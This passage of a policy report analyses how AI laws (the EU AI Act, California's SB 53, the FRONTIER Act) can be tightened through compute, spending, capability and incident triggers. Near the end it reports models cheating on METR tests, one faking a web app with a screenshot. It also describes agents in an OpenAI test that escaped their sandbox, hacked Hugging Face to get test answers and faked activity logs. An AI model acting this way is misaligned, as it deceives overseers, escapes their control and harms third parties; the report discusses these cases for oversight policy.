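The Commission's treatment of therapy chatbots shows how the procedure can stall. It accepted that they might harm people's mental health. It noted that medical device law covers some of them, that the most harmful might break the Act's ban on manipulation, and that most of the others fit none of the listed high-risk uses. It chose to see how the current rules work before considering a change. If it later wanted to add chatbots that fall outside all eight high-risk areas, it would need Parliament and the Council to pass a new law.

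Several respondents also wanted a ban on AI that tries to read people's emotions in migration procedures. The Act currently classes such systems as high-risk. The Commission saw no immediate need for a ban, because it had no evidence that the high-risk rules were failing to protect people. But nobody could have had that evidence, because the rules weren't in force yet. After the 2026 delay, they won't start until December 2027. The member states argued similarly that it was too early to revise rules that had barely begun to apply. If the Commission keeps to this standard, it may find little reason in its yearly reviews to change the high-risk list before 2028.

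The evidence was also old by the time the Commission published its findings in May 2026, because it covered incidents only up to the end of May 2025. One member state had suggested banning AI systems designed to make malware that could damage critical infrastructure. The Commission thought other laws probably covered the risk and listed it for monitoring. In the meantime, as AI improved, the US government had become worried enough about cyberattacks to ask Anthropic to restrict two general-purpose models.

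*The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to how information reaches the people who revise the Act. The Act creates many bodies that are supposed to learn from experience, but it doesn't define a technical system for passing what they learn to the Commission at scale. The paper suggests building such a system on technical sandboxes, which are controlled settings for testing AI systems.

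**The model threshold.** The Commission can change the threshold for models with systemic risk much more easily, because it doesn't have to show that any particular use is dangerous. So far it has struggled to decide whether to act. It planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local companies, and Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. An internal note listed the review among the Commission's priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). But by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, even though dozens of models were about to cross the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming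 test*).

Article 97 limits the Commission's powers to adopt delegated acts. Once the Commission has adopted an act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. If both say early that they won't object, the act takes effect sooner. Most of the powers last for five years from August 2024 and then renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either can also revoke a power at any time, though acts already in force remain valid.

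A delegated act could therefore take effect within months of a decision to tighten the rules. But the Commission's delegated powers mostly let it change which systems the Act covers, and much less what the Act requires of them. It can't use these powers to ban a practice or to require developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model. If a new model needed such rules, the EU would have to pass ordinary legislation.

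**New bans.** Ordinary legislation has nevertheless produced the clearest tightening so far. The July 2026 law bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A general-purpose system falls under the ban if people can easily use it for this and its provider hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The bill went from proposal to adoption in under eight months, and the bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

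That is much faster than the original Act, but may be hard to repeat. The same law postponed duties due to start in August 2026, so its supporters had to pass it before then. The bans moved quickly partly because they were in a bill that companies wanted.

### California, New York and Illinois

California considered letting an official update its frontier AI law, but settled for yearly advice. A draft of SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Legislators removed that power in September 2025, along with independent audits that would have begun in 2030, to meet opponents' objections. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for the vote, lists both removals among more than a dozen changes, most of which narrowed the bill.

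Under the final law, the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, a copy of the clause, lists what the department has to consider. It should look at similar definitions in federal law and international standards, and consult academics, companies and the open-source community. It should also prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer work out before training starts whether the law will apply.

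The recommendations are not binding. If the legislature accepts one in 2027, the change would normally take effect in January 2028, a year after the report. The Attorney General could have changed the definition without waiting for the legislature, though writing regulations also takes time and companies might have challenged them. The department's review also covers only who must obey the law, so if a new kind of risk called for stricter duties, the legislature would have to notice that itself.

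The legislature will at least have more evidence than before. From January 2027, the state's emergency services office must send it a yearly summary of serious safety incidents at frontier developers, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both summaries leave out trade secrets and anything that might endanger public safety. Late changes to the bill also limited some kinds of incident to cases where harm has already occurred, so legislators may hear less about near misses.

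Much of what SB 53 requires in practice can change without action by any of these officials. The law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but doesn't set the standard the framework has to meet. Each company must review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes an important change, publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days. A company can therefore tighten its safeguards much faster than a legislature could, but it can also loosen them if it publicly explains why.

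New York and Illinois have passed frontier laws with the same components: published safety frameworks, other disclosures and incident reports. New York also set up a permanent office within its Department of Financial Services, whose duties to oversee large developers and report every year give it a reason to notice problems. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls required transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Because laws like these contain few technical requirements, they rarely go out of date, but they also leave most of the tightening to companies.

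Revision is also more likely because three states have similar laws. If California's legislature ignores a warning, New York's or Illinois's may act on it, and a company that sells nationwide might apply the strictest state's rules everywhere.

### The Great American AI Act

A draft bill in Congress could have taken that possibility away. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. It would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, but not laws about how people use or deploy them. This preemption would end after three years unless Congress renewed it.

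The draft would replace the state frontier laws with federal duties that closely resemble SB 53's. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, and state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards. On paper, some rules would be stricter from the start, because developers could owe up to $1 million for each day they broke the safety requirements, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation.

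The sunset clause would push Congress to revisit the subject, because companies that prefer one national rule would need a new law to keep it. Members who wanted stricter duties could demand them in exchange for their votes. If preemption were permanent, the companies would keep the national rule as long as Congress did nothing. A sunset on preemption is therefore more useful to supporters of tightening than a sunset on a safety duty, which would give the same advantage to their opponents.

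But Congress might renew the preemption without adding anything, and while it lasts, only Congress could respond to a danger in how companies develop models. A harm that built up within three years would be done before the states regained their powers. And since a model can be dangerous before its release, states would lose the power to regulate development, where acting early might help most.

Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the current floor for state AI laws into a federal ceiling, Roll Call reported. Trahan's office had already argued that national standards belong at the federal level because the federal government can implement them better. Both could be right. A federal regulator with access to the models might well do a better job than three states, but the states would be the only backup if it didn't.

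### Adaptive or future-proof law

Some lawmakers try to avoid revising a law by wording it broadly enough to cover future developments, which lawyers call future-proofing. In *Adaptive Regulation*, Schrepel (2026) argues that this fails when a technology doesn't fit the categories a law is built on. The first draft of the AI Act classified systems by their purpose, so it had no sensible category for a model that could both diagnose illnesses and write software. Legislators had to add a chapter. Schrepel thinks they could do so only because ChatGPT came out before they had passed the Act.

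In *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, Schrepel (2025) argues that laws should be "future-responsive". Basic rights and liability would stay in the main statute, while officials could update technical thresholds quickly. Regulators would continuously receive machine-readable data. National authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups could also start a review when events crossed a threshold set in advance, so the Commission would no longer be the only body able to start one. Postponing a law makes none of these changes, Schrepel points out, so a rigid law is still rigid when it takes effect a year later.

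Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to propose amendments "if necessary", and Article 7 lets it remove high-risk uses as well as add them. Schrepel's *The Future-Proof Fantasy* therefore goes slightly too far when it says that the Commission doesn't have to propose amendments when technology changes and can't remove high-risk uses. But the Commission still decides what is necessary, so the paper's main complaint stands.

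Broad wording can also reduce the need for amendments. In its 2026 report, the European Commission found that the Act already covered a considerable number of the practices people wanted to add. If the courts agree, those practices don't require an amendment. But this can also be a convenient reason to do nothing. Legislators still wanted an explicit ban on sexual deepfakes, partly so that companies would know what the law required of them.

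Schrepel takes seriously the objection that adaptable law creates legal uncertainty. Companies can't plan if officials may change the rules at any time, and officials with that much freedom may enforce them arbitrarily. This is a real problem for a developer about to invest heavily in a model. The objection is weaker against contingent laws, which set out years ahead what will happen and when. SB 53 also reduces the problem by calling for definitions that developers can apply before they start training.

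Giving companies certainty can make stricter rules less effective, though. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system already on the market before the rules apply is mostly exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. If a company sells a single unit before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model afterwards. That may be fair to the manufacturer, but a stricter rule can take years to reach the products that prompted it.

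A second worry is that delegation weakens democratic control. Few voters know who wrote a delegated act, and Parliament can only accept or reject it. The limit to "non-essential" matters is supposed to keep important choices with elected legislators, but whether a law covers a company is important to that company. California's legislators had a good reason to keep control of the definition of a covered developer, even if lobbying also played a part. Contingent laws also do better here, because elected legislators vote on the strict terms and a later legislature that disagrees has to repeal them in public.

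A power to tighten rules can usually also be used to loosen them. The first delegated acts that the AI Act now requires under Article 2(13) will limit some companies' duties where another EU law already gives equivalent protection. France and Germany saw the power over the model threshold as a way to ease the burden on their companies. This flexibility can be useful, because a government that started too strict should be able to relax its rules. The speed limits that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend move in both directions as the regulator learns.

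A law can make its rules harder to loosen than to tighten. The Commission may remove a use from the high-risk list, or limit duties under Article 2(13), only if overall protection doesn't fall. Article 51(3) has no such condition, so the Commission can raise the model threshold to keep up with the state of the art without showing that the models that would no longer face the strictest duties are safe.

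## Triggers based on computing power and company size

The model threshold that the Commission can raise is set in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is 10^25 operations, and the threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times higher, at 10^26. Lawmakers chose these numbers, which don't measure danger, because they wanted a trigger that works before anyone knows what a model can do.

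Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that regulating models by their capabilities would be more direct, but developers may discover a model's capabilities too late, after it has done serious harm or been stolen. They can estimate training compute in advance, and usually do, because they have to budget for it. The companies that run the data centres may be able to check the figure afterwards.

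Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model passes the threshold or the developer expects it to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The Commission can therefore learn about a model before it exists, earlier than it could by testing the finished model.

### Counting operations

For most language models, a rule of thumb gives the total:

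training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable connections in the network, and tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion operations, or 3.8 × 10^25. That is almost four times the EU threshold but less than half of California's. As a result, EU law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, but SB 53 doesn't classify it as a frontier model.

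Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe this method and another that starts from the hardware. In one of the Commission's examples, given in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a model took 370,000 Nvidia H100 chip-hours to train. The Commission puts its training compute at 6.5 × 10^23 floating-point operations, which implies that the chips ran at about half their top speed. Anyone with the data centre's records could do this calculation without knowing how the developer designed the model.

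### What the count misses

Both methods require someone to decide which operations count as training. When compute thresholds were new, people usually assumed that about 99 percent of training compute went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, report that later stages of training had come to use 10 to 20 percent and many observers expected that share to grow.

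Lawmakers who set a computing threshold would have to decide what counts towards it. If a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, does the lost work count? Does the compute used to generate artificial training text? If a large model helps to invent a more efficient design, should its compute count towards the next model? Regulators have settled a few such questions. For example, when they decide whether a small model counts as general-purpose, they include the compute that went into the larger model it came from, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). But two states with the same threshold could count differently, and companies would have a reason to arrange their training so that the total stayed just below it.

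The compute a model uses while running is a bigger problem. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have built models that reason at length before they answer. A model's training compute is fixed once training ends, but what it can do afterwards depends partly on how much computing its users pay for. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite an OpenAI researcher, Noam Brown, who likened the gain to a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency. Even if that figure is a thousand times too high, the remaining 100-fold gain is ten times the tenfold gap between the EU and California thresholds.

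A smaller version of o1, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell outside SB 1047, an earlier California bill, vetoed by Governor Newsom, that set a threshold of 10^26 operations. People can also run hundreds of small models together on one task, which may be as dangerous as running a single large one.

Legislators could count the compute used to run a model as well as the compute used to train it. But developers can't know before training how long people will run the model on a problem, so the trigger would lose its main advantage, which is early warning.

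### How a fixed line drifts

Developers keep reducing the training compute needed to reach a given capability by improving algorithms and data. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations to reach takes about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. Threefold was a common estimate in 2024, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) arrived at a similar figure from the falling price of using models.

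Estimates that compare training compute with capability directly now tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, or ninefold counting only the most efficiently trained models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute and finds a weighted average of about 60-fold a year, though the median is 16.

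| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | Compute needed after two years for what took 10^26 | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | *The Price of Progress* | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central estimate | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 9-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most efficient models | 1.2 × 10^24 | 13 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

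Sixfold is the most reasonable single figure for now, although the same paper's range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. At the sixfold rate, an ability that first appears in a model at California's threshold could appear in a model below the EU's threshold about 15 months later.

The computing power needed for a given capability is also unlikely to fall smoothly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, the switch to the transformer design that today's language models use. The gains also depend on scale. An earlier estimate put the gain for large models at 22,000-fold over ten years, but for models trained with very little computing power it may have been only about 20-fold. A regulator who lowered the threshold by the same factor every year might be too strict for several years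 and then suddenly much too lax.

Bengio and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, which means it increases tenfold in about 17 months. As a result, more and more models exceed any fixed compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counts 24 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165, with 81 of them above 10^26 FLOP.

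These two trends require opposite corrections. If regulators want to watch only the most capable models, they should raise the threshold as training runs grow. Belfield writes that the 10^26 threshold was meant to rise this way so that it would always cover only a few systems. But if regulators already know that a certain ability is dangerous, they should lower the threshold as that ability becomes cheaper to produce. A single threshold can't do both, because raising it to spare ordinary companies may also exempt a model just as dangerous as last year's best.

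*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for a global limit on training runs and suggests adjusting it whenever a model matches an earlier one's test results with less compute. Another option is to count "effective compute", which gives a developer's total more weight as its methods become more efficient. Both make sense in principle, but they require measuring the efficiency of new methods, and current estimates vary too much to support a precise legal limit.

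### What makes a good threshold

For Bommasani and colleagues, the main test of a threshold is whether it fits the purpose of the rule. A law meant to spare start-ups can use headcount or revenue. If the aim is to prevent misuse, test results fit better, and if the worry is that society depends on a model, the number of users does. They add three practical criteria:

- *Determination time*: how early anyone can know the value. A developer can't follow rules about its training data if it learns only after release that those rules applied.
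- *Measurability*: how hard the value is to measure, and whether people agree on the method.
- *External verifiability*: whether outsiders can check it. They cite an earlier AI law in New York, where companies decided for themselves whether they were covered and widespread non-compliance followed.

Training compute does well on the first criterion and fairly well on the other two, as long as people agree on what counts toward the total. It does worst at matching the rule's purpose, because it doesn't reflect how many people use a model or what they use it for, and different kinds of model need very different amounts of compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan found nothing in the research literature to suggest that models above 10^26 operations are especially likely to be catastrophically dangerous. Most supporters of SB 1047 had defended the number only as a rough way to capture the next generation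 of models.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute should never be the only test and works best as an easy first filter for finding developers who deserve a closer look. They also want lawmakers to be able to replace compute with another measure, because changing the threshold won't help if compute stops tracking capability.

The AI Act comes fairly close to this. A company whose model exceeds the 10^25 threshold can argue that it doesn't pose a systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing one, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It can consider the model's test results, size and number of users, among other things. This makes the drift less harmful, provided that somebody notices the smaller model in time. California's SB 53 includes no such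 power, so a model below its threshold is not a frontier model.

### Regulating companies instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would mostly regulate large AI companies instead of using models as the trigger. Their sample wording covers a company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. A covered company would have duties for all its frontier AI work, whatever the size of any one model.

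They compare regulating AI companies with regulating finance. A drug stays much the same after it ships, so regulators can approve one drug at a time. Financial products change quickly, and a failure inside a bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. Frontier AI is more like finance. A developer may let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its security, and no threshold for individual models would cover either case. If regulators supervised the company, they also wouldn't have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one.

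One objection is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this trick in banking and labour law, and that it would be obvious in an industry with so few frontier companies. Lawmakers can also count related companies together. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) does this for companies under common control. A draft federal statute by Ball would treat a 25 percent voting stake as control.

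Bommasani and colleagues are sceptical of company-size thresholds for different reasons. Small companies can build influential and possibly dangerous models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek has shown, and even Anthropic and OpenAI may look small by headcount. A general size threshold would also catch huge companies in other industries that are only trying out AI. That last objection is weak against a threshold based on AI spending, which would exclude a supermarket chain with a small AI team.

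A spending threshold can miss dangerous models because the cost of training a model with a given ability falls even faster than the computing power required. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year. Combined with a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, this would make a given ability almost eight times cheaper to train every year. A training run that costs $1 billion now could be matched for about $16 million in two years. The company that did so might be far from the frontier and well below the spending threshold, yet have a model with the same dangerous ability.

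Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. They say strict limits on possessing such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work, and they would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They still think the largest developers need separate rules, since the newest dangers would probably come from them. This is a good argument for supervising these companies, but it leaves a government without a trigger for older dangers once the models that pose them become cheap.

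They also expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, but this is only partly true because spending is growing quickly too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, not much slower than the fivefold growth in training compute. However, a spending threshold counts each company once, however many models it releases, so it can still cover roughly the right companies after its dollar figure is out of date.

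### SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act

California's SB 53 combines the two approaches. A company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and must publish a report on the model when releasing it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) notes that this requirement applies regardless of the company's revenue. Only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework.

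Revenue is an odd measure for this purpose. A laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a very powerful model before it sells anything. SB 53 would give such a laboratory the lighter duties, although it might be taking the same risks as a company with many customers.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, adds spending to the test. Jay Obernolte introduced it in July 2026, with Lori Trahan among the cosponsors, a month after the two released the Great American AI Act. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The bill divides developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the tiers as follows.

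| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
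| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Give a licensed outside organisation continuous access to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Obernolte) that tying the rules to AI investment would let smaller innovators keep building. The tiers should achieve that, but because a company has to meet every part of a test, it can avoid the heavier duties by falling short on one. A laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. Requiring either high revenue or high spending, rather than both, would close this gap, though it would also bring in some companies that do little at the frontier.

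The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also allow its thresholds to be raised but not lowered. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to review them at least every two years, taking into account advances in efficiency. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, an ability that took 10^26 operations at one review would take 2.8 × 10^24 two years later, but Congress would have to pass another law to lower the threshold. States probably couldn't make up for this either, since the bill would stop them from imposing new duties of their own on developers in these areas.

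The Under Secretary could make the duties stricter, however, because the bill requires a yearly review of the minimum standards for safety frameworks. The Commission's powers, by contrast, mostly affect which systems the AI Act covers. A government would need both kinds of power to respond quickly to a new danger.

The bill's strongest measure is an emergency order that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. Each finding would have to rest on tests, incidents or other evidence about what the model does, rather than on compute or spending.

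Yet the order could apply only to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a model trained with less compute proved equally dangerous, the Secretary couldn't use this power against it, however strong the evidence. The compute threshold is a sensible way to decide which developers a regulator should routinely inspect, but a poor limit on emergency powers. A power to designate smaller models, like the EU's, would let the Secretary act on evidence of danger regardless of training compute.

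## Triggers based on capabilities, incidents and forecasts

A law can impose stricter rules when a model shows a dangerous ability in a test, when an accident happens, or when a forecast suggests that an accident is becoming likely. These triggers are more closely tied to the danger itself than computing power or spending.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule of the form "if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place". If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer has to delay the model's release, and sometimes its development. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, calls X a "tripwire capability" in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), his primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

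The primer's main example is advice on weapons. Few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon, and very few of them would want to. A model that could replace an expert adviser would give that knowledge to everyone with access to the model.

In this example, the tripwire is the ability to coach a malicious amateur so well that they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky suggests that the amateur might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant experience, and that a substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent.

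The developer then has to find out whether a model has this ability. Ideally, it would give the model to people like the amateur, ask them to make a weapon, and compare their results with those of a group working without the model. Nobody can run that experiment safely, so researchers look for substitutes:

- Volunteers attempt the hardest steps in a laboratory with something harmless, such as a germ that can't spread between people. This comes closest to the real question, but it is slow and expensive.
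- A human expert plays the part of a future model and advises volunteers by text chat. The chats reveal where expert advice matters most, and researchers can turn those moments into quick automated tests.
- The model answers questions about chemistry and biology. In 2024 this was the most common approach.

If a model has the ability, the developer may release it only in a form that reliably prevents even a determined user from getting the advice. The developer must also store the model's parameters so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. To meet the first condition, it might train the model to refuse, use other AI systems to watch for dangerous requests, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge, and then have a separate team try to defeat these measures. A developer that can't meet both conditions shouldn't release or keep the model.

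An open-weight model could hardly meet the first condition, because anyone who downloads it can undo the training that makes it refuse. Applied strictly, the commitment would rule out open release of any model with the ability. Karnofsky does not settle whether that would be worth losing the large benefits of open models.

Like a contingent law, the commitment can appeal to people who doubt that AI is dangerous, because they expect it to require little more than running tests. It also gives a company a reason to start building safeguards before it needs them. It is better suited to sudden disasters than to harms that build up from many small incidents. Karnofsky thinks it may be best to watch for those gradual harms and react to them. Waiting also usually does the least damage with harms of this kind.

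### Choosing the tripwires

Later in the same year, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six tripwires. A model would cross one of them if it could:

- advise an amateur on making a chemical or biological weapon;
- help a moderately funded state programme to make far more damaging weapons of this kind;
- raise such a state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services;
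- dramatically speed up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws;
- make professional persuasion far cheaper for the effect it has;
- automate AI research, or dramatically speed it up.

A threat qualified only if it carried a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The safeguards also had to be difficult to adopt, because developers can adopt easy ones straight away without a trigger.

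People who set tripwires can identify the right danger and still misjudge how urgent it is. Karnofsky thought the case for costly safeguards was probably weaker for the two cyber tripwires than for some of the others, partly because software makers could use the same models to find and fix flaws. But in 2026, the risk of cyberattacks led the US government to ask Anthropic to restrict two models.

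The easy tests also stop being useful once models do well on them. A model that does badly on textbook biology questions is unlikely to be able to guide someone through making a weapon, but one that answers them all may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore wants each tripwire to come with a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could feasibly run within about a year. For the first tripwire, the model might have to guide an amateur through an entire harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. If it succeeded, no practical test could rule out the danger, and Karnofsky thinks the developer should then act on the strong possibility that the model has the ability.

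A contingent law could include commitments of this kind. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for policies that start automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; published in *Science* in May 2024). Strict requirements would take effect if AI advanced quickly, and would relax if progress slowed. Such policies would still not start until somebody found the dangerous ability.

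### Company safety frameworks

By mid-2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks, since revised, that tied safeguards to what a model could do. OpenAI's framework rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. OpenAI promised to release a model only if it rated medium or below after safeguards, and to stop developing any model that still rated critical. Anthropic's framework set out a series of "AI safety levels", modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with stricter security and protection against misuse at each level. Google DeepMind's framework listed critical abilities but left the company to choose the safeguards case by case.

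These promises have had some effect. In 2025, some companies added safeguards against biological weapons to their models without waiting for proof of danger or for a law.

But Karnofsky never expected voluntary promises to be enough, and wrote that developers should eventually face stricter rules than they would set for themselves. The primer also suggests that early commitments could include an escape clause, freeing a company from its promise if a less careful rival was close to building a more capable model. The clause is understandable, since a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to that rival. But it could also let the commitment lapse during a race, when the public would need it most.

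Karnofsky hoped policymakers could begin to turn proven commitments into regulation in about two years. Two years later, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of agreement on requiring companies to publish and implement safety frameworks, and cites legislation in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. But the laws in the first three states let each company choose which abilities to test for and which safeguards follow, so a state would struggle to punish a company for writing a weak framework.

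### Abilities that tests miss

No capability trigger will fire if tests miss the dangerous ability. A model that fails a test may succeed with different instructions, further training or better tools, so testers need time and skilled researchers to get the best performance out of it. Tests can also overstate a model's ability if it has memorised the answers to similar questions.

Newer models are also harder to test because they can tell some tests from real use and because they cheat. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found in 2026 that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. One model, asked to update a web app, took a screenshot of a fake version instead. If testers don't notice the cheating, they learn little about whether the model could have done the task honestly.

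Developers can allow for some of this error with a buffer, making the safeguards compulsory when a model seems to be approaching the tripwire. The buffer has to be longer than the time needed to prepare the safeguards. If better security takes a year to build and the trigger fires six months before a model becomes dangerous, the company must either pause for six months or leave the model vulnerable to theft during that time. Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever be able to rule out a tripwire capability completely, even with a generous buffer.

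### Incident reports

An accident is harder to dispute than a test score. Some AI security experts had long expected that only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would create enough public pressure for new rules, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). An incident trigger can make the response to such an event more orderly if governments hear about incidents.

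California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Four kinds of incident count:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's parameters without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
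- A catastrophic risk comes true, which means that more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or that the damage exceeds $1 billion.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test meant to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

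New York and Illinois use the same definition. An incident has to cause actual harm to fall into any of the first three categories.

The definition faced its first big test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and confined the models to a sandbox without internet access. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how AI agents built on the two models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to OpenAI's test. An investigation described by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, found that about 700 agents joined the attack and that the agents faked parts of their activity logs.

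Nobody was hurt, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably met some of its criteria, since the agents may have deceived OpenAI and the test was meant to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company. It was much less clear that the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

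This is a serious flaw in the definition, because a report is supposed to make an investigation possible, and often nobody can tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk has risen, until someone has investigated. The public learned what happened here because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI let outside investigators in, but they could examine only 18 days of activity, although the company had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had responded. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that by late August OpenAI itself wanted California to strengthen the law.

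The EU's definition is broader in some ways. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. A serious incident can involve death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. An attack like the one on Hugging Face fits the cybersecurity category much better than it fits anything in SB 53.

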